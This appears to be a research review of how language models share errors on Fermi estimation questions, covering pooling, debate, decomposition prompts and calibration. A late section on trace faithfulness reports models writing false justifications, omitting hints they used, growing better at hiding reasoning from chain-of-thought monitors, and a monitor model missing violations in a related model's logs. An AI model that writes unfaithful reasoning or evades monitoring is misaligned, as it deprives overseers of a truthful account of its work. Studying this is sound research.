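The pull is also hard to correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from each model's estimates to the true values on nine-tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. This removed the model's overall bias, which was towards high answers in all 15 models, but left the item-level variance unchanged. The fitted line even moved extreme estimates closer to the middle. A very high estimate is often high because the model overestimated on that question, so raising every large estimate to compensate for the pull would make those estimates less accurate on average.

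### Is the answer key wrong?

To check how much of the shared error comes from mistakes in the answer key, Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed closely with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32. They found 29 such questions among the 529. Only four could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

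Removing all 29 lowered the typical cross-model error per question by only 5.3 percent, from 1.41 to 1.34 orders of magnitude, so large mistakes in the answer key are not the main source of shared error. But the audit would miss an answer in the key that is wrong by a factor of 10, or one that is wrong on a question where the models disagree.

### Debate produces agreement

In another part of the experiment, the copies in a team twice read each other's answers and revised their own. In teams of five, the typical spread of the answers fell by 93 percent, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with exactly the same number on at least half of the questions.

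Their accuracy hardly changed. The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for one answer, 2.25 for five combined answers and 2.23 after the debate, a total improvement of 2.1 percent for fifteen times as much computation. The item-level error was the same before and after.

Debate between copies of a model can correct a mistake that only one copy made, but the copies have no independent information about an error they all make. Suppose a coffee market is worth $150 million and five copies estimate it at between $400 million and $600 million. After reading each other's answers, they may all settle on $500 million, and nothing in the exchange gives them a reason to move to $150 million.

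Even the small improvement in accuracy probably came from the chance to revise. Copies that saw only their own previous answer improved at least as much as copies that read their teammates' answers. The first group's answers also moved further apart, so the improvement did not depend on convergence.

Because of a software fault, at least one copy in 22.5 percent of the teams received a teammate's number in garbled form. Leaving those teams out didn't change the findings for copies of one model. Among teams that mixed different models, the fault affected a third and changed the result, so Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debates between different models.

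### Why mixing models did not beat the best one

Without any debate, Fortuna and Bertalanič also scored all 4,928 possible combinations of two to five of their models. Almost every combination had a smaller error than its members' own teams had on average, by a median of 6.3 percent. But no combination was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. (When they combined answers by the median instead of the geometric mean, one of the 4,928 was.)

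A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the better of two unbiased models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the other has k, and their errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(1 + k² + 2rk) ÷ 4

This is below 1, the variance of the better model alone, only if k² + 2rk is less than 3. With independent errors, averaging helps as long as the weaker model's error is no more than 73 percent larger than the better model's. With a correlation of 0.6, the limit falls to 23 percent, and with 0.83 it falls to 9 percent. In teams of five, the runner-up's average error was about 11 percent larger than that of gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is rough because the formula uses squared errors, but even a slightly weaker partner can cancel the benefit.

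Giving the better model more weight would help only a little. With k = 1.11 and r = 0.83, the best possible weights reduce the typical error by less than 1 percent.

### When pooling works

Chuang and colleagues reported much larger gains from pooling. They asked each of ten older models the 15 container questions thirty times and compared the median with one answer at a temperature of zero. They measured error as the distance from the true value divided by the true value.

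| Estimator | Error of one answer | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.8 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| University students | – | 0.57 |

The variance model from earlier explains both findings. Pooling reduces only the scatter of repeated answers, and the weak models' answers varied widely. For the cup that holds 62 marbles, Mixtral's thirty answers ranged from 0 to 73,384, with a median of 81. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from pooling, as the variance model predicts when most of the error is common to all the answers.

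Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the same 15 questions to 14 of their models and found both patterns. Only gpt-oss-20b had a large gain, 21.7 percent, and its intraclass correlation on these questions was only 0.19. Its thirty answers were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones.

Chuang and colleagues' measure of error also makes the gains look larger. The error of an underestimate can't exceed 1, while the error of an overestimate has no limit. Mixtral's answer of 73,384 has an error of about 1,183 on this measure, but is off by 3.1 orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale. Answering zero to every question would give an error of 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median and better than Mixtral's. A pooled estimate can therefore improve greatly on a single answer and still be poor.

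Their second test set supports a similar conclusion. Its questions were about 2024 figures, such as Ford's quarterly sales, and most included the figure from a year earlier. For seven of the nine models tested, the median answer had an average error of 8 to 10 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for repeating the earlier figure.

### Ranges that are too narrow

If repeated answers agree because they share an error, their spread understates the uncertainty. If a model's errors were normally distributed with an intraclass correlation of 0.906 and no overall bias, a range covering 95 percent of its repeated answers to a question would contain the true value less than half the time.

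Models also give ranges that are too narrow when asked for them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used the Science Olympiad questions to build a test called FermiEval. They asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges that should contain the answer with a stated probability. The 99 percent ranges contained it about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty barely helped. For example, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time at a stated 90 percent, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99.

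Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the distribution it has inferred, leaving out the tails. If so, combining the ranges from many queries would recover the model's whole distribution, but that distribution could still be centred on the wrong value.

Their practical remedy, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers. They measured how far the true value lay outside the model's range on each of 500 such questions, then widened every new range by enough to have covered 99 percent of the known cases. This brought the coverage close to 99 percent. The method works because the distance to the true value includes the shared error as well as the scatter, but the guarantee holds only on average over similar questions, so a range for an unusually misleading question could still be far too narrow.

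### Multiple-choice questions and forecasts

Language models also share errors on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

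Independent solvers can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 percent of mistaken answers and the others 15 percent each, two independent solvers who are both wrong will choose the same option 54 percent of the time. The excess agreement may partly reflect how people write multiple-choice questions. Fermi questions have no wrong options to choose from, so the correlations on realFP are harder to explain this way.

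On legal questions, as on Fermi questions, a vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often did not select the correct answer.

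In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and likens the three models to a single forecaster with some noise.

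That conclusion is too strong. The models may well share misconceptions, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't establish it. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The human figures also come from other research, so they may not be comparable.

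Pooling worked better in a newer study of forecasts, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). Douven asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Two methods that learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine the models' forecasts were more accurate than any individual model on 94 later ones. No model could have seen the outcomes of these later questions in training, and the frontier models were only 8.9 percent better on them than the small ones. Pooling was easier here than on realFP because the models were closer in accuracy and the combination rule drew on known outcomes. Douven still found the models substantially less accurate than the market.

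### Would stronger models share less error?

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no closed or frontier models, and the evidence on whether more accurate models share more error is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option, even when they came from different companies. On the Science Olympiad questions, however, the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, also had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.70. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest, 0.97, so size alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

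Longer reasoning might also change the errors themselves, because a model that can check its first estimate with a second method might find a mistake it would otherwise repeat in every answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič name extended reasoning and looking up values for individual factors as two untested ways to reduce the item-level error.

The analysis covered only the models' numerical answers, not their formulas, so the 59 percent of error variance the models share could come from using the same formula, putting the same wrong numbers into different formulas, or misreading the question in the same way.

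## Does giving models different decompositions reduce the shared error?

If language models share errors because they use the same formula, giving each model a different formula should make their errors less alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways of doing this. The most promising one reduced error slightly, but the reduction could be due to chance. It is also unclear from their prompts whether the models used the assigned methods to reach their numbers.

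Most of the tests used a pool of five different models, which answered the realFP questions in teams of three or five. In the baseline, every model received the same instruction to break the quantity into a short chain of factors. Baseline teams of five had an average error of 2.26 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 180, so these were weak estimators. In the table, a negative number means a smaller error.

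| Change | Compared with | Change in team error (OOM) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different template for each team member | Same prompt for all | −0.104 | −0.196 to −0.015 |
| A short strategy instruction for each model | Same prompt for all | −0.013 | −0.091 to +0.067 |
| Factors listed for a calculator | Same prompt for all | +0.540 | +0.363 to +0.720 |
| Calculator and reference constants | Calculator alone | +0.279 | +0.082 to +0.478 |
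| Calculator and short instructions | Calculator alone | +0.195 | +0.017 to +0.372 |
| Calculator and different units | Calculator alone | +0.123 | −0.064 to +0.312 |
| Temperature of 1.0 | Temperature of 0.4 | −0.005 | −0.024 to +0.013 |
| Steering of activations | No steering | +0.008 | −0.038 to +0.053 |

### A template for each team member

In the first test, each member of a team of five received a different template:

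- break the quantity into a chain of factors, as in the baseline;
- start from one known quantity of the same kind and adjust it by a ratio, without listing smaller factors;
- set a lower and an upper limit, tighten the weaker one and take the geometric mean;
- write an equation in symbols, check its units and then put in numbers;
- use only quantities that are known or can be bounded, and check the result by an independent route.

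Team error fell by 4.6 percent. The p-value was 0.022 before correction, but running six tests raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Fortuna and Bertalanič used Holm's correction, which multiplies the third-smallest of six p-values by four. The corrected p-value was 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they combined answers by the median instead of the geometric mean, it was 0.306.

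The variances look more encouraging. The item-level variance fell from 5.12 to 4.62, while the variance of answers to the same question rose from 3.98 to 4.53. The sum hardly changed, so single answers varied about as much as before but shared less of their error. This is expected if the templates made the errors more diverse. But the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 also fell, from 51.5 to 49.4 percent, so some of the new templates may be better than the baseline prompt. Ruling this out would require teams whose members all use the same new template.

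The templates didn't guarantee different formulas either. For the coffee-shop question, a model could reach Route B by listing a chain of factors, writing an equation in symbols, or using only quantities it could bound.

### Short instructions

Fortuna and Bertalanič also added a short instruction to each model's baseline prompt, telling it to use one of the six patterns described earlier, such as top-down or bottom-up. Each model kept the same instruction throughout, so the results can't show which patterns work better.

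The comparison with the baseline is still useful for judging this particular allocation, because the same models took part in both. It makes an improvement of more than about 0.09 orders of magnitude unlikely. Both variances barely changed, which suggests that the instructions had little effect on the models' numbers.

### Factors for a calculator

In another test, each model listed its factors as numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, and a calculator computed the result. Team error rose by 0.540 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose to 66.9 percent. Using a calculator should have reduced the error if lost powers of ten were a major cause of it.

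Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose bad factors, and that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than one wrong intuition. MacGregor and Armstrong found something similar in people, whose decomposed estimates of Argentine immigration were far worse than their direct guesses.

The format may also be to blame. The models weren't allowed to add or subtract, and they had to list numbers without units. For Route C, a model that writes 400 × 250 × 6 and forgets the 360 days gets the takings for one day, and the missing factor is hard to notice without units.

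Adding reference constants made the results even worse. The list was the same for every question and included the population of the world, the density of steel and the average mass of a human body. Few of these would help with the coffee-shop question, so this didn't test whether looking up the values a particular decomposition needs would help. Assigning different systems of units, such as metric or imperial, didn't make the calculator method work either.

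### More varied answers from the same prompt

Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models increased the typical spread within a team of ten from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude. Accuracy hardly changed, with a gain of about 1 percent at most. A formula that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to forecasts explains how this can happen:

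squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose two answers have log errors of +0.6 and +0.2. Their average squared error is 0.20, and their average squared distance from their mean is 0.04. The difference, 0.16, is the squared error of the mean. If a higher temperature moves the errors to +0.8 and 0, the first two figures rise to 0.32 and 0.16, so the squared error of the mean is still 0.16. Extra spread reduces this error only if the average squared distance rises by more than the average squared error of the individual answers.

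Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing models helped with forecasts, whereas on realFP no mixture clearly beat the best model. Their best team of five forecasts came from four different models. However, they allowed at most three forecasts per model, which ruled out single-model teams, and they picked the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried to change a model's strategy by adding a vector to its internal activations. They got one such vector by framing a question top-down and bottom-up and taking the difference between the resulting activations. In teams of five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, they steered one copy towards top-down, another towards bottom-up, and the other three along different contrasts, such as conservative versus generous.

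On 150 questions, steering the copies toward top-down or bottom-up solutions changed the team estimates by about 0.08 to 0.11 orders of magnitude. This was more than the difference between repeated runs without steering, but the estimates didn't become more accurate. The stored results contain only team errors, so nobody can check whether the steered copies wrote the kinds of solutions they were steered toward.

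Skipping one of the model's 28 layers, by contrast, reduced team error by about 0.28. Every copy skipped the same layer, so the improvement did not come from diversity. The result needs confirming on more than one model.

### The final number comes before the reasoning

It is unclear how to interpret most of these tests because the models had to give the final number before the reasoning, with their thinking modes off. This applies to the baseline prompt, all five templates and the short instructions, as printed in the appendix. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't list this among the study's limitations.

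A language model generates each part of its answer based only on the text before it, so factors written after the number can't affect it. A template can still influence the number, because the model reads the template before answering. Some models may also have ignored the format and reasoned before giving the number.

Experiments on other tasks show that a model's answer can depend on whether it explains its reasoning before or after choosing. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three small models on questions about affordable housing. When Qwen and Gemma chose an answer before explaining it, more than 96 percent of their choices matched those they made with no explanation. When they explained first, the match fell to 79 percent for Qwen and 65 percent for Gemma. Reasoning first therefore changed some answers, but this comparison doesn't show whether it improved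 them.

The evidence on whether answering first hurts accuracy is mixed. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that putting the conclusion first removed the benefit of a reasoning prompt, but it tested this on only a single puzzle. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it answered first.

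A model may reason before answering and still give an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and data set. But the tasks included spotting anachronisms, and an estimate that multiplies several numbers probably depends more on its written steps.

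The tests of templates and short instructions therefore show what happens when a model reads about a method before giving a number. They are weak evidence about what would happen if the model carried out the method. The temperature test has the same problem, because sampling more randomly could change the number directly but could not lead the model to write a different decomposition first.

The calculator prompt is the only one where the factors come first and determine the answer. Its poor results suggest that the order wasn't the only reason the other tests failed. But the models still had to list all the numbers before explaining any of them, and they gave the units and checked that they cancel only at the end. The test therefore doesn't show how models would do if they reasoned about each factor before choosing its value.

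### Tests with reasoning models and forecasts

No published test seems to assign different decompositions to reasoning models on Fermi questions. The nearest test, in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), ran gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and chose each answer by a vote among eight attempts. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38.

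Mixing strategies produced no clear gain in Nitarach's scores. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the scores don't support this, since runs with the same prompt ranged from 34 to 42.

Nitarach's explanation is that errors at a high temperature are already uncorrelated, so different prompts have nothing to improve. The calculation behind this is flawed because it estimates the correlation separately for each problem, using a formula that gives −1/(N − 1) whenever some of the N attempts are right and others wrong. For eight attempts that is −0.143, the figure reported, and any other mix of right and wrong attempts would have produced it too. As with Fermi questions, shared errors can be detected only by comparing attempts across many problems.

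In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) studied numerical estimates, such as the average funding of a certain type of company. Their standard prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. They varied o4-mini's reasoning effort, GPT-4o's temperature, and both models' system prompts and answer formats. None of these changes made much difference. Both models are now old, and the experiment didn't vary the decomposition.

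Asking one model for several estimates at once isn't a reliable substitute for giving models different decompositions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates in models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect depended on the model and the task. In a later preregistered test, asking for weights as well as several estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the prompt didn't ask for a different method for each estimate.

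Short strategy prompts haven't improved forecasts much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found limited evidence that one-paragraph prompts changed accuracy, and one of them reduced it.

Researching the parts of a question looks more promising. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

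The forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4 percent of resampled sets of questions, so the improvement is probably real. But these forecasts also drew on more research, some of it two days newer. Separating the benefit of decomposition from that of the extra information would require researching the undivided question at the same time and with the same effort.

### Every model with every decomposition

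The missing experiment would have every model use every decomposition on every question. The template test covered only five of the 25 possible pairings of model and decomposition on each question. The table uses invented log errors for the coffee-shop question to show why the other 20 pairings matter.

| | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Model 2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

A researcher who sees only Model 1 with Route B and Model 2 with Route C can't tell whether the gap of 0.5 comes from the models or the routes. With all four results, the researcher can see that changing the route makes a difference of 0.4 and changing the model only 0.1.

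The researchers would specify the formulas themselves, because two models given a general template can arrive at the same formula. The models would write out their factors before the final number, and coders would check that they had used the assigned formula. Repeating part of the experiment with the final number before the factors would show how much the order matters.

Researchers could then group the same answers into different teams, such as five models using one decomposition or one model using five. If different decompositions help, teams that mix them should beat both teams that use only the best decomposition and teams that use only an average one.

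Judging by the template test, an experiment with as many answers per question would need about 1,100 questions to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.104 in a single test. Five models, five decompositions and four answers per pairing of model and decomposition would produce 110,000 answers, less than a twentieth of the number Fortuna and Bertalanič collected in their main experiment.

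### Wrong formulas and wrong factor values

To tell a bad formula from bad inputs, researchers would also need to keep each formula fixed and replace the model's factor values with correct ones. The log error then splits into two parts:

error from factor values = log₁₀(result with the model's values) − log₁₀(result with correct values)

error from structure = log₁₀(result with correct values) − log₁₀(true answer)

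Suppose people spend $300 million in the city's coffee shops, and a model uses a formula that leaves out kiosks. The formula gives $240 million with correct factor values and $480 million with the model's own. In base-10 logs, the error from structure is −0.10 and the error from factor values is +0.30. The total is only +0.20 because leaving out kiosks offsets part of the error from the model's values.

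A valid formula gives the correct answer when its inputs are correct. If the models' shared error disappears when they receive correct values, wrong values caused it. If the error remains, the models probably share a bad formula or a misreading of the question, or the answer key is wrong.

When wrong values cause the shared error, the crossed design can show whether different decompositions would help. Researchers would measure the correlation between two models' value errors, first when both use the same formula and then when each uses a different one. A much lower correlation with different formulas would mean that varying the decomposition reduces shared error. If the correlation stayed the same, the models would need better data.

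realFP allows a rough version of the test with correct values. Liu and colleagues describe three forms of the task, in which a model receives the question with the relevant facts, with relevant and irrelevant facts, or alone. But the relevant facts also give away the formula, and they fit only the one reference solution. A proper test needs questions with several valid formulas and a reliable value for every factor.

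Jhang's results suggest that current models can choose a suitable formula when a problem is familiar and supplies all the numbers. On questions that required combining a base rate with the accuracy of a test, a short written calculation brought the error close to the lowest possible level. Fermi questions are less standard, so this doesn't show that models choose good formulas for them.

Another version of the experiment could let the models look up each factor. Their sources would then matter as well as their formulas. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that agents given different evidence were less prone to herding than agents given the same evidence.

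## When models agree on an estimate, how can a correct answer be told from a shared mistake?

Experiments with known answers can measure how much error models share. Someone who has asked two models about the coffee-shop market and received $216 million and $234 million has only the two numbers. Suppose each model's estimates have no overall bias and a log standard deviation of 0.5, a typical error of about a factor of 3.2. The average of the two then has a standard deviation of

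0.5 × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ 2]

where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. This is 0.39 when ρ is 0.2 and 0.49 when it is 0.9, so a strongly correlated second model adds almost nothing.

Correlated models also agree closely more often. The gap between the two log estimates has a standard deviation of

0.5 × √[2 × (1 − ρ)]

which is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.22 at 0.9. If the errors are normally distributed, the weakly correlated models come within 0.1 orders of magnitude of each other on 13 percent of questions and the strongly correlated ones on 35 percent.

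Accurate models also agree often. Two independent models with a log standard deviation of 0.16 each have the same distribution of gaps between their estimates as the inaccurate pair with a correlation of 0.9. The accurate pair's average is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the inaccurate pair's by a factor of 3.1, but you couldn't distinguish the pairs from their gaps alone, however many you had.

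Suppose an estimator thinks the models are equally likely to be accurate and independent, inaccurate and strongly correlated, or inaccurate and weakly correlated. After seeing a gap of less than 0.1, the estimator should give the first two cases about 42 percent each and the third about 15 percent. The agreement has raised the probability that the models are accurate and the probability of a large shared error by the same amount. Telling these two apart requires other information, such as the models' record on similar questions with known answers.

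Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of 16, at least one is wrong by a factor of 4 or more, however correlated their errors are. If the two estimates agree, both could be right, or both could be wrong by any factor.

Copies of one model can agree almost perfectly and still be badly wrong. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the middle half of five answers from Llama 3.3 70B typically spanned less than 0.01 orders of magnitude, but its typical answer was off by a factor of about 25. For gpt-oss-20b, the same spread was typically 0.30 orders of magnitude, but the typical error was only a factor of 9. A wide spread doesn't indicate accuracy either, since Llama 3.1 8B typically had a spread of 0.78 and was off by a factor of more than 700.

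Using more models doesn't necessarily help, because no weighted average of the 15 models could cancel the pull towards a million that they share.

### Comparing the formulas as well as the answers

An estimator who can see the models' steps can also check whether they used the same decomposition.

| Decomposition | Answers | What this suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | The models' inputs have a similar product | They may share a wrong input or omit the same thing |
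| Same | Far apart | The models disagree about at least one factor | The factor they agree on may be wrong too |
| Different | Close | The parts that the formulas don't share support each other | The models may share an input, have errors that happen to match, or remember the same answer |
| Different | Far apart | At least one formula or input is wrong | The formulas may have different estimands |

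When two models use the same formula and get similar totals, their factors may still differ. Over a 52-week year, one model could take Route B with 400,000 customers, 2 visits a week and $5 per visit, and get $208 million. Another could use 600,000 customers, 1 visit a week and $6.50 per visit, and get about $203 million.

Models from different companies can also be less independent than they appear. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

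If two models use the same formula but get very different totals, people will naturally check the factor that differs, such as the number of visits, and may miss an error in the $6 that both totals depend on.

Close answers from different formulas are the best evidence of the four, if the formulas share no uncertain input. But a model may have worked backward from a figure in its training data. Suppose two models were both trained on a published estimate that people spend $220 million a year in the city's coffee shops. One calculates 500,000 × 1.5 × 52 × $5.64, and the other calculates 400 × 250 × 360 × $6.11. Both products are $219.96 million. Routes B and C seem to confirm each other independently, but both answers come from the same published figure. If that figure covers the whole metropolitan area, both answers are too high for the city.

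An oddly precise guess such as $5.64 is a warning sign, but rounding could easily remove it. A better check is to change the city's population in the question from 1 million to 1.5 million and keep the residents' habits the same. A model that really used Route B should then raise its answer by about half.

When different formulas give very different answers, the estimator should first check whether they estimate the same quantity. If they do, the gap shows that there is a mistake to find.

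### How much agreement should one expect anyway?

Researchers who report that models agree too much need a baseline for how much independent models would agree. A common baseline uses only accuracy. If two independent models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, both should be right on 36 percent and both wrong on 16 percent, so their results (right or wrong) should match on 52 percent.

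Differences in question difficulty raise this figure. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of the easy half of a test correctly and 30 percent of the hard half. If they are independent within each half, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of the easy questions and 58 percent of the hard ones, or 70 percent overall. Their overall accuracy of 60 percent gives a baseline of 52 percent agreement, so 18 percentage points would count as excess agreement, all of it due to differences in difficulty.

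Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in practice. They reanalysed two leaderboards of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used, with a null model, meaning a model of what independence would look like, that includes difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the ability of the language model, d is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly ability affects the result. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted this probability from each result (1 or 0) and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. Without the difficulty term, the correlations were mostly positive. Adding that term reduced them sharply and turned some slightly negative.

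They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, there is a null model that explains all of it. The proof gives each question a hidden type, which is the list of models that answer it correctly. Once the type is known, every model's result is certain, so no correlation remains. With m models, there are at most 2ᵐ types. A null model like this is useless in practice, but it shows that the data alone can't determine how much agreement is excessive. The analyst has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as harmless.

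A test can also miss the similarity between models if it includes only similar ones. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation nearly vanished, because questions that all the models missed looked hard. It reappeared as they added models from other developers, some of which answered those questions correctly.

On the larger leaderboard, models clustered by developer and family rather than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real similarity between models. They leave the question open for the other leaderboard, and they don't conclude that models are independent. They recommend justifying the null model and the set of models in advance, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

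For Fermi estimates, difficulty alone explains less. A hard question can make two models' errors larger without making them err in the same direction. If each model is equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the other, their log errors are uncorrelated however much the questions vary in difficulty. To explain the correlation of 0.59 on realFP, a null model would also need a term for each question that shifts all models' estimates in the same direction, perhaps because the question's wording is misleading or its answer key is wrong. One can always add such a term, but the models' errors would still be shared.

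Averaging leaves the shared error in place whatever its cause, so someone who relies on the average doesn't need to settle this dispute. But the cause matters when choosing a fix, because rewording a question won't supply a fact the models lack.

Asking the models again won't reveal a mistake that comes from a gap in their shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by a shared training sample from failures caused by randomness in training. Suppose a group makes up one case in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample would lack evidence about it. Retraining with different random seeds wouldn't help. If five models each had a separate sample, the chance that all five lacked the group would be only 0.7 percent. The theory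 concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to several language models trained on text that lacks a fact about coffee shops.

### Do the written steps show where the number came from?

Comparing decompositions is useful only if the reasoning traces are faithful, meaning that their written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be valid, meaning that its steps correctly lead to the answer, without being faithful. The trace with the $5.64 coffee is an example.

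In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of models' traces on synthetic school mathematics problems. A program can check every step against the quantities that step should use. They trained small models from scratch on valid traces. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6 percent of correct answers had invalid traces.

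More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. A similar mistake in Route C would be multiplying 400 shops by 250 seats per shop when the formula needs 250 customers per shop. The total would look fine, so a person or program that checks only the multiplication would miss the mistake.

Training on invalid traces can make a model slightly more accurate. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled part of the text in the training traces, accuracy on problems with 20 operations was 83.9 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for models trained on clean traces, though none of the traces the model then produced passed the check. These models were tiny, and the study didn't measure faithfulness, so it can't show how often a current model's trace misrepresents its computation.

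Tests with hints come closer to measuring that. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. After the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. A model could similarly use a remembered market figure in an estimate without mentioning it.

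Failing to mention a hint doesn't make the whole trace false, though. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026, according to Exame, that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test rejected. For example, a model may remember a price of $6 without saying where the price came from, and still multiply by $6.

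Stronger models may need their written steps less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well someone can monitor a model through its reasoning, but they expect monitoring to become harder. A Fermi estimate with four factors is short enough that a current model can probably do it without writing anything down.

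Reasoning traces still contain useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

A model checking a similar model's work can also miss more problems when it sees the reasoning. Exame describes a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of the violations in GPT-6 Astra's action logs, and 51 percent when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of logs or explained the change, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots, which is a reason not to let a related model judge whether an estimate's steps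 make sense.

### Building a test question

To find out how often agreement means accuracy, researchers need questions for which they can check the answer, the formula and every factor. The synthetic mathematics problems are a useful example because each one comes with a complete record of which quantities depend on which. But they supply all the numbers, so they test only whether a model combines them properly. A test of Fermi estimation would also have to make the model guess numbers.

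1. Define the quantity exactly and find its value from a source other than a model. For the coffee market, the question would state the year, the city limits, whose spending counts, and whether kiosks, tax and tips are included. Tax records could give the total. An AI judge is a poor substitute, because Kim and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, and so exaggerated the accuracy of weaker models.

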